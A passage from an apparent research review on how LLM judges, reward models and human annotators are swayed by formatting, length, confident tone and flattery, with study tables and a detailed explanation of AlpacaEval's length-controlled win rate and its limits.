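| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
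| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| Zephyr | 38% | 50% | 27% | 58% |

GPT-4 Turbo also preferred answers with exclamation marks 81% of the time and answers with an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure", 89% of the time. URIAL's example answers combine a friendly opening with a numbered list, and GPT-4 Turbo would probably have rewarded both even if the rest of the answer had stayed the same.

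Correcting one bias doesn't necessarily correct the others. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several known biases. After the retraining, its preference for bold fell from 96% to 78%, but its preference for lists rose from 69% to 84%.

To study human preferences, Zhang and colleagues counted features in the answers that users had chosen or rejected on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the chosen answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones, and lists appeared in 39% and 32%. The gap for bold was wider in GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, at 43% against 17%. But these counts compare different answers, not edited versions of the same answer. A stronger model may write better answers and also use more bold text, so the counts can't establish that people were voting for the formatting.

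### How little training data it takes

Zhang and colleagues then investigated how a model develops such a preference. They took preference data (pairs of answers with a label for the better one) and removed every pair in which either answer used the feature they were studying. They trained one reward model on the remaining pairs, and others on those pairs plus a few in which only the preferred answer had the feature.

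| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The starting dataset had about 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.14% is around 100 pairs at most. Adding them took the reward model from no preference on lists to scoring them higher seven times out of ten, possibly in part because the filtered data contained no counterexamples. Ordinary preference data has plenty of lists among both preferred and rejected responses, so 100 extra pairs would probably matter less there.

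The effect carries over to models trained on these scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained an already tuned Llama 3 model to score well on their reward models, it used more bold text and more lists, even when the reward model had been trained on the filtered data. Chat models commonly go through this kind of training before anyone uses them as judges, so small differences in the data may explain why the judges in Soumik's table have quite different preferences.

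### When the worse answer has the better style

A judge's preference for a style would do little harm if it only broke ties between equally good answers. To test whether it can also outweigh a real difference in quality, researchers have given the more attractive style to the worse answer.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, did this with reward models. For each of 1,327 questions, they collected a correct and an incorrect answer and had GPT-4o produce three versions of each: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in markdown. (On safety questions, "correct" means helping with a harmless request or refusing a harmful one.) Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons, which they divide into three groups:

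- *easy*, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style
- *normal*, where both answers have the same style
- *hard*, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style

*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the same test, explains why easy and hard comparisons are separated. A reward model that uses length or markdown as a cue for quality will do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones, so a single average could hide the problem.

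Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest reward models of the time, was right in only 46.6% of the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. The version based on Llama 3.1 averaged 70.1% over all the comparisons, so it could often recognise a correct answer, but style cancelled out that ability in the hard ones. In one example, a different reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

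Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a similar test on 18 judges, including seven reward models. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs where people had already chosen the better answer. A language model then removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. The result is a flip rate, meaning the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Some of the results were:

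| Judge | Flips from length | Flips from formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Auto-J-13B (tuned for judging) | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (reward model) | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| Skywork-Reward V2, Llama version (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% |

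Models differ in which of the two biases affects them more. Length misled o4-mini more than twice as often as formatting did, while formatting misled Claude more often than length did. Formatting had the larger effect on six of the seven reward models. The newer Skywork model did much better than the older one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to more and cleaner preference data.

The flip rate also counts verdicts that change at random. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, the edits turned 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts correct, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts turned wrong and 118 turned correct, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The high flip rates in the table are therefore good evidence of bias, but the lowest ones may be largely noise.

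Another choice by Zhou and colleagues probably makes the formatting figures too low. To make sure that the edits hadn't reversed which answer was better, they kept only the pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the answer that humans had originally chosen. Gemini had the strongest preference for markdown of the judges in Soumik's experiment. If formatting led Gemini to choose the other answer, the filter removed that pair, along with the evidence that formatting had affected the judgment. The filter left 304 of the 500 formatting pairs.

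### Newer judges and padding

The judges in these studies are mostly from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two LLM judges from 2024 with five from 2026. It also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text.

Their length test used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one of which was less clear and coherent. GPT-4 Turbo added on-topic but redundant sentences to the worse answer in one test and to the better answer in another. A judge that favours padding makes more mistakes when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that is biased against padding makes more mistakes when the better answer is padded. The table gives the change in how often each judge chose the padded answer, in percentage points.

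| LLM judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | −1 | −18 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, GPT-4o hardly reacted to it, and all five newer judges penalised it. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed the penalty, because the 2026 judges already preferred the better answer 94% to 98% of the time and the worse one had almost no votes to lose.

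Lukassen and colleagues also measured how often each judge changed its verdict when sent the same pair again, and subtracted this rate from the rate of changes after an edit. They call the remainder a bias if it is clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100. By this standard, all five 2026 judges and three of the typed decision models are biased when the better answer has the padding. Another typed decision model, Clef Flash, is biased in favour of padding on the worse answer.

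"Bias" may be too strong a word for the 2026 judges' behavior. The prompt did tell them to ignore length, but padding also makes an answer less clear. The better answer had been better mainly because it was clearer, so a reader might well change preference too.

These results seem to conflict with JudgeBiasBench, where o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 quite often chose the worse answer when it was longer. But the edits were different. Lukassen and colleagues only added redundant sentences, while Zhou and colleagues lengthened the worse answer and also shortened the better one, which could easily have removed something useful. This explanation fits Hu and colleagues' finding, from an older judge, that detail helps an answer and repetition doesn't.

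Lukassen and colleagues didn't test markdown, so we can't tell from their study whether the preference for it has faded in the same way. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, every LLM judge became less likely to choose it, by 61 points for GPT-4o and by 55 to 77 points for the 2026 judges. These figures combine cheerful answers with sad, angry and fearful ones, so we can't infer much from them about the friendly tone in URIAL and RIDE.

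### Is a "same content" edit ever neutral?

All of these experiments assume that the edit leaves the value of the answer unchanged, but an edit can easily change it by accident. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the markdown from their answers without altering the content, the average correct answer to a safety question shrank from 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols can't account for more than half of an answer, so some of the content must have been removed too. The average for coding questions fell much less, from 664 tokens to 628.

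The direction of the edit may also matter. Zhang and colleagues removed the lists from answers that a model had written with them. Text written as a list can read badly as prose, for instance because it lacks the words that connect one point to the next, so a judge that prefers the original might be reacting to the clumsy edit. Adding lists to good prose would instead risk making the version with lists worse. Running the test in both directions would help separate the effect of lists from the effect of clumsy editing.

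Even an edit that leaves the content unchanged can affect how useful an answer is. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking or installing software, and bold labels help a reader find the relevant part. Soumik acknowledges that judges may be tracking a real advantage on technical questions, where their preference for markdown was strongest. An example from Zhang and colleagues arguably supports this. GPT-4 preferred one of two explanations of how to calculate a building's shadow, but changed its ranking when the other gained some bold text. Zhang and colleagues present this as style beating substance, but both explanations reached the same correct answer, and the original winner's main advantage was more formal notation, which many readers would find less useful than clear labels.

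Preferring the formatted version isn't always a mistake. Asking people which version they prefer, as Soumik did, is a reasonable start, but people can like a layout that doesn't help them. A more convincing test would measure how quickly and accurately they find a fact or follow the instructions. A layout that passed this test would benefit users, but that wouldn't show that the base model knew more.

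### What this means for URIAL and RIDE

Judges differ so much that a restyled prompt could score well with one and gain little with another. URIAL's main scores came from GPT-4. The closest model for which there is evidence is GPT-4 Turbo, which strongly preferred lists, bold text and affirmative openings, so some of URIAL's gain over plain examples probably comes from those features. RIDE's scores came from GPT-4o, the judge closest to neutral in Soumik's experiment. That makes a large formatting bias in RIDE's results less likely, but there are several reasons not to rely on this inference.

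GPT-4o was close to neutral on markdown on average, but it favoured markdown on factual questions and on following instructions. If RIDE's test questions are mostly of these kinds, as seems likely, the relevant score is nearer +0.35 or +0.40 than +0.10.

The judge's prompt also affects its preference for length. GPT-4o's length score was −0.04 when Soumik asked only for a verdict and a reason. It rose to +0.26 when he asked for step-by-step analysis first, and to +0.28 when he added a rubric that included completeness and depth of reasoning. RIDE's judge also rated depth. These scores come from only 50 pairs, but they suggest that GPT-4o's lack of a length preference depends partly on the prompt.

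A choice between two answers is also hard to convert into a rating. A judge with a tiny but consistent preference for markdown would choose it every time, giving a bias score of +1, yet might rate the two versions 4.5 and 4.4. Formatting could also affect ratings more than choices, because a judge that sees one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with and may mistake a polished layout for quality.

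In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o gave 50 ordinary answers an average rating of 9.12 out of 10 and wordier versions of them 8.78. This suggests that GPT-4o doesn't reward wordiness in ratings either, but the test was much better at detecting a penalty for length than a reward. Gao and colleagues had picked the 50 questions whose ordinary answers GPT-4o rated highest, so the scores had little room to rise. Scores for a 7-billion-parameter base model's answers, which average around 4 out of 5 in RIDE's tests, have more room.

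Gao and colleagues also found that the choice of judge can reverse a comparison between two sets of fine-tuning data. They trained one copy of a Llama model on 50 ordinary answers and another on 50 answers with added features such as wordiness or references to authorities. GPT-4o rated the first copy higher, at 8.86 against 8.46. JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned for judging, rated the second higher, at 8.57 against 8.51. JudgeLM's difference is tiny, but it was in the same direction with 10 and with 30 training answers.

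Anyone testing a restyling method could measure the effect of formatting with little extra work. They could strip the markdown from a sample of the model's answers, read the results to make sure nothing else had changed, and have the same judge rate both versions with the same prompt. The difference in ratings would estimate how many points the formatting is worth in that study, which no general test of the judge can do.

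## What human annotators reward

Soumik's two readers were too few to settle whether people share the model judges' preferences. Larger studies, with crowd workers, lawyers and clinicians, suggest that people favor lists about as much as models do. People respond less consistently to length, and they often miss factual errors in answers that look good.

### Wrong answers against short ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, chose 40 questions that need no special expertise. They had GPT-4 write a correct answer of about 100 words to each, along with several deliberately flawed ones, and edited any that lacked the intended flaw. Some flawed answers contained minor factual errors, mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Others contained major errors, including bad advice, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing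 and yoga. Others had the facts right but contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Every version also came in a 50-word form.

In all, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, and GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the answers. Twenty annotators described as experts judged 200 of the same pairs. They were required to have a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was more in English than in the topics.

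Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains points by winning. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
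| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Wu and Aji's main finding is that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are too short or ungrammatical. All four groups of judges did this when the answer had one minor error. That preference may be reasonable, because a 100-word answer with one wrong name may still be more useful than a correct 50-word answer. When the answer had several major errors, only the crowd workers preferred it to the short correct one. The experts rated it well below both the short answer and the ungrammatical one.

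Among crowd workers, halving a correct answer's length lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by only 66. Among experts, the same changes lowered it by 133 and 270 points. The crowd's preferences were weak, though, since their ratings imply that the badly wrong answer would score only about 58% against the short correct one. The expert ratings are rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

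GPT-4 had by far the strongest preference for length, with a gap of 386 points between the long and short correct answers. It was prompted to consider the level of detail, but some of its explanations listed major errors in the wrong answer and it still preferred that answer to the short correct one.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji propose collecting separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This table shows how many points a correct answer lost for being short.

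| Question asked | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 121 | 133 | 386 |
| Which is more accurate? | 93 | 140 | 42 |
| Which is more helpful? | 62 | 229 | 375 |
| Which has better language? | 29 | 41 | 216 |

When GPT-4 rated accuracy and helpfulness separately, it almost stopped treating length as a sign of accuracy. It now rated the short correct answer above the long one with several minor errors (1158 against 993). Its preference for length mostly moved to its helpfulness ratings, where it makes more sense.

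The crowd workers improved much less. Even when asked only about accuracy, they scored short answers with major errors at 955 points and short correct answers at 963, presumably because a better question doesn't help someone who hasn't checked the facts.

These results come from three independent requests to GPT-4. URIAL's judge gave all its ratings in one reply, so those ratings may be more easily influenced by its overall impression.

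### A confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone instead of length. They asked chat models to summarise articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some answers and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors. Hosking and colleagues also checked about 60 answers for each kind of instruction themselves.

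| Tone of the answers | Crowd found factual errors in | Researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the answer styles by number of errors in exactly the reverse of the researchers' order. They reported the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Few answers were checked, so the differences within the last column could partly be luck, but the gap between the two columns for assertive answers is much too large for that. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased.

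In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors in answers and another rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. People also preferred longer answers, until repetition became a problem.

The same experiment produced a halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different question. Annotators rightly called it irrelevant but were also more likely to call it factually wrong, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. If GPT-4's factuality ratings have a halo effect, switching to crowd workers therefore probably wouldn't remove it.

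Annotators also gave assertive answers higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. URIAL's examples are more friendly than authoritative, so this is not a direct test of them. Citations could mislead readers in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues use the term "authority bias" for a preference for citations regardless of correctness, but they tested models, not people.

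### Lists, padding and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of people and models, because both judged the same edited pairs. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length or list structure, and then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair had been edited by the model. For length, list structure and flattery, three crowd workers judged each of 100 pairs and had to justify their choices.

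People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the pairs with a clear majority, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. But the reward models chose the version with list structure 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. People's rate is far above the 57% for markdown in Soumik's check, and it comes from many more readers. However, the questions were short and factual, which may suit lists particularly well.

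Annotators also agreed much more about lists than about length. Judging from the agreement figures, all three made the same choice in about two-fifths of the structure pairs but only about a sixth of the length pairs. So the average reader may dislike padding, but many readers don't mind it.

LLM judges chose the flattering version, which agreed with and praised the user, roughly 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and reward models also chose it far less often than LLM judges did. A friendly greeting isn't the same as flattery, but this is a reason to be careful with the engagement scores in the URIAL and RIDE papers.

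### Lawyers and clinicians

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to compare answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision, nuance and so on. The lawyers preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time, but it was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so they could have achieved this result by judging length alone.

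Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers came back to judge 300 of the new pairs. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate how much of the original preference came with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

preference before = 50% + Q + L

preference after = 50% + Q − L

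L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original lead over chance. The plausible range is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

In the model, the rewrite changes only which answer is longer. That assumption is doubtful because a much longer legal memo may well cover more issues, and Yang and colleagues stress that they can't separate length bias from real quality. Also, in the original pairs, the lawyers were no more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was bigger. This suggests that they noticed which answer was longer but not by how much.

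The lawyers also scored some answers against detailed checklists, and the better answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time. When the better answer is almost always the longer one, a method that ignores length will look worse than one that rewards it. The comparison therefore can't show which method is fairer, and the low figure doesn't count against Wu and Aji's advice to judge each quality separately.

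In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Differences in length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did. Clinicians liked GPT-OSS-120B most, but they failed it on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3-70B, which ranked second to last in preference.

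These results are less damning than they look. The models didn't all answer the same questions, and completeness is a substantive quality in a medical answer. A clinician who considers two answers equally safe also has to choose between them on some other basis.

### Readers who had to rely on the answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how people use an answer rather than which answer they prefer. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

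Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, a reader who is guessing will be more confident in the correct one 50% of the time. The figure was 54% for readers of the long explanations and 57% for readers of the nine-word version, which isn't a meaningful difference.

People then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. They had little knowledge of their own to rely on, like many people who ask an assistant a question. The experiment varied length but not markdown, so it can't show whether lists have the same effect.

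### Is style part of the value?

One view is that style is a large part of what people want from an assistant. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, objects to the phrase "just style transfer" and argues that style is "intertwined" with information. Lambert's example is that retelling known stories can produce a new bestseller such as *Sapiens*. On this view, making a model more fun to use is a real benefit even if it gains no new knowledge, and a score that removes the effect of style also removes something users value.

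The opposing view is that quick ratings reward the appearance of effort. Checking a fact takes work, while anyone can see at a glance that an answer is long, organised and confident. Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators look for such shortcuts, and that a pleasing answer isn't necessarily useful. A reader who acts on a wrong answer may discover the problem only after the rating is submitted.

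The two sides agree more than they seem to. Lambert grants that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, but complains that many researchers pursuing benchmark scores pushed "chattiness" (length, heavy markdown, emojis and lists) much too far. Lambert also attributes the popularity of the Llama 3 chat models to answers that were more succinct and clever than their rivals', so the style people value needn't be long.

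Whether these preferences reflect real value depends largely on whether people would make the same choice after using the answer, which preference studies rarely check. The case for real value seems strongest for lists, since people choose them consistently and they plausibly make an answer easier to follow. It is weakest for a confident tone, which made people miss errors. But when Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the confidence expressed in the explanation matched the model's actual confidence, readers became better at recognising wrong answers. Length is harder to judge, because people tend to reject pure padding but reward longer answers that might contain more information.

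### Why agreement doesn't clear the judge

An LLM judge can agree with people because both make the same mistake, so the agreement researchers often cite to defend a judge doesn't prove that it is accurate. Suppose people and a model both always pick the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is less accurate in 40 of 100 pairs. They will agree on all 100 pairs and be wrong about accuracy in 40.

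Wu and Aji measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51, while no other pair of judges exceeded 0.14. Yet both models rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, so their agreement didn't mean their ratings were right.

Human raters can also agree with one another because they overlook the same errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, annotators agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a similar scale. In the second, annotators recruited in much the same way missed most of the errors that the researchers found.

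Another reason to expect LLM judges to share human biases is that developers commonly train models on human preferences. In a sample of the data Bharadwaj and colleagues used to train their reward models, human annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of two answers was a list. A model trained on such choices will probably also score lists higher.

This affects how much weight to give the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts that Zheng and colleagues reported, and the 87.8% in the URIAL paper. The first figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts. According to Wu and Aji, including them lowers that study's agreement between LLM judges and people to about 60%. Even the higher figures would be good evidence only of what people like. That is enough to predict which assistant users will choose, since a bias the judge shares with users helps the prediction, but not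 to establish that restyling makes answers more accurate.

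## Length-controlled win rates

Even if a longer answer wins on merit, a researcher comparing two systems needs to know how much of the lead comes from length. Dubois and colleagues estimate what the AlpacaEval win rate would be if both systems' answers were the same length. They do this by fitting a regression to the judge's existing verdicts, without generating new answers.

### The regression

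The regression predicts how likely the judge is to prefer the tested model's answer to each question. In slightly simplified notation:

predicted preference = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers give more than 50% and negative numbers give less. The three terms inside it are:

- *the model term*, θ, which is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline and is the same for every question
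- *the length term*, φ × tanh(d / s), where d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is a coefficient for how strongly the verdicts follow length
- *the question term*, ψ × γ, where γ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison

The tanh function flattens large differences in length. It is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three, so the first standard deviation matters far more than the third. The question term mainly improves precision, because some questions suit the baseline better than others and accounting for this leaves less unexplained variation in the verdicts.

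To get the controlled win rate, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions:

controlled win rate = 100 × average over all questions of logistic(θ + ψ × γ)

For example, ignore the question term and suppose that θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.21, which gives a raw win rate of about 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is about 40%, so the judge would usually choose the baseline if the answers were equally long.

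Suppose those figures came from a base model with restyled demonstrations. With plain demonstrations, θ and φ are the same, but the answers are one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The raw win rate is then about 27%, and the length-controlled rate is still 40%. Restyling therefore adds 28 points to the raw win rate but does not change the length-controlled rate.

### Keeping the properties of a win rate

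Dubois and colleagues designed the equation so that the result still behaves like a win rate. When a model is compared with itself, all three terms are zero, and logistic(0) is 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so a 40% win rate becomes 60%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, usually lose these properties.

A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard first estimates how difficult each question is. A separate regression for each model then estimates the other coefficients, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. A base model with two different prompts counts as two models, each with its own φ, so the correction for the same amount of extra length can differ between the two prompts.

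Dubois and colleagues also had to deal with a way to game the length-controlled win rate. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters except the ones that beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression would then attribute the short answers' losses to their length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

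Their remedy is to regularise φ by adding a small penalty to the fit for a large length coefficient. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. This lowered the cheat's controlled score to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw score, and had almost no effect on models that did not use the cheat.

### Asking the same model to write more or less

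If length control works, the 41-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers should shrink. Dubois and colleagues also gave the same two instructions to five other models, with these results:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
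| GPT-4 (gpt4_0613) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's gap shrinks to 10 points, and Mixtral's almost disappears. Across all six models, the standard deviation over the concise, ordinary and detailed versions falls from 25% to 10% of the score.

The improvement is less impressive for the weaker models. For gpt4_0613, length control reduces the gap between concise and detailed answers from 13.8 points to 12.2. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca-7B, the gap grows slightly. Their relative variation falls largely because length control raises their scores, so a similar gap is a smaller share of the score.

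Measuring the gap in percentage points slightly understates the method's effect, because win rates near zero can differ by only a few points. On the log-odds scale, gpt4_0613's gap shrinks by about two-fifths, but Alpaca-7B's still doesn't shrink. Of the six models, Alpaca-7B is probably the closest in size and win rate to the base models in the URIAL and RIDE papers. It's also unclear how small the gap should be, since asking for detail can improve an answer in ways that don't depend on its length.

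### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Less sensitivity to length is useful only if the scores also become more accurate. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

Length control mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write less. Gpt4_0613 rose 20 places. A preference-trained version of Mistral, which wrote more than twice as much, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

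*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, reports that length control instead lowered AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena votes on hard English prompts, from 0.960 to 0.924 across 14 models. With so few models, moving one by four places can lower the correlation by about 0.035, so this is weak evidence that length control does harm. It does show that the improvement from length control depends on the models and Arena votes used.

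Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may vote on surface features more than on factual accuracy. A high correlation with Arena across dozens of very different models is also weak evidence that length-controlled win rates can correctly rank two closely matched prompts.

### What the length coefficient picks up

As an estimate of the direct effect, the controlled win rate can be biased by anything that makes answers both longer and better. The regression estimates φ by comparing questions where the model's answers were longer than the baseline's with questions where they were shorter. If the model's answers are longer on subjects it is strong in, the regression attributes some of the value of their content to length through φ, and setting the length term to zero removes that value. The question term doesn't correct this, because it measures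 how difficult each question is for the baseline, not which subjects the tested model is strong in.

The error makes the controlled score too low for a model that usually writes more than the baseline. It makes the score too high for a model that usually writes less, because the regression attributes to shortness some losses caused by a lack of knowledge. People using the truncation trick create this second error deliberately, and regularisation only partly removes it. Prompted base models can benefit from the same error unintentionally. With URIAL, they averaged 171 to 200 words on Lin and colleagues' test, while the baseline's answers on AlpacaEval average 364.

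Length control also becomes unreliable when a model's answers are nearly all much longer or much shorter than the baseline's. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval questions at five set lengths and compared the results with its ordinary answers:

| Words requested | Average words | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
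| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Length control works well up to about 700 words, reducing a range of 50 points to about 10. Beyond that, the controlled score drops by 18 points, though the raw score falls by only four. A likely reason is that almost every answer in the last row is far longer than the baseline's, so tanh is close to 1 on nearly every question. The length term is then almost constant, like the model term, so their effects can't be separated using the data alone. The split between them depends largely on the regularisation and the assumed shape of the curve.

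*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the three-term regression but uses binned smoothing, on the grounds that the form of the length effect is hard to know in advance.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to give the judge answers of similar length, most simply by discarding all other pairs. *reWordBench* (2025) checks a new training method this way, keeping only pairs whose lengths differ by at most three tokens. The new method still won 52% to 58% of them. But each test had only 100 to 250 pairs left, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points. Questions that two systems happen to answer at similar length may also not be typical.

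Hu and colleagues avoid discarding pairs by preparing several baselines. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers from the table above. If the tested model's answer is 250 words long, the judge compares it with the baseline answer from the 200–400 word set.

Preference training made the TÜLU 2 models' answers 39% to 45% longer. On ordinary AlpacaEval, it raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the 7B model, 6.5 for the 13B and 8.3 for the 70B. With matched baselines, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so 68% to 84% of the original gain remained.

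Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work with language models to judge the same comparisons, and they conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable. These are some of their results, as win rates:

| Model and instruction | People, usual baseline | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | GPT-4 Turbo, controlled | People, matched baseline | GPT-4 Turbo, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
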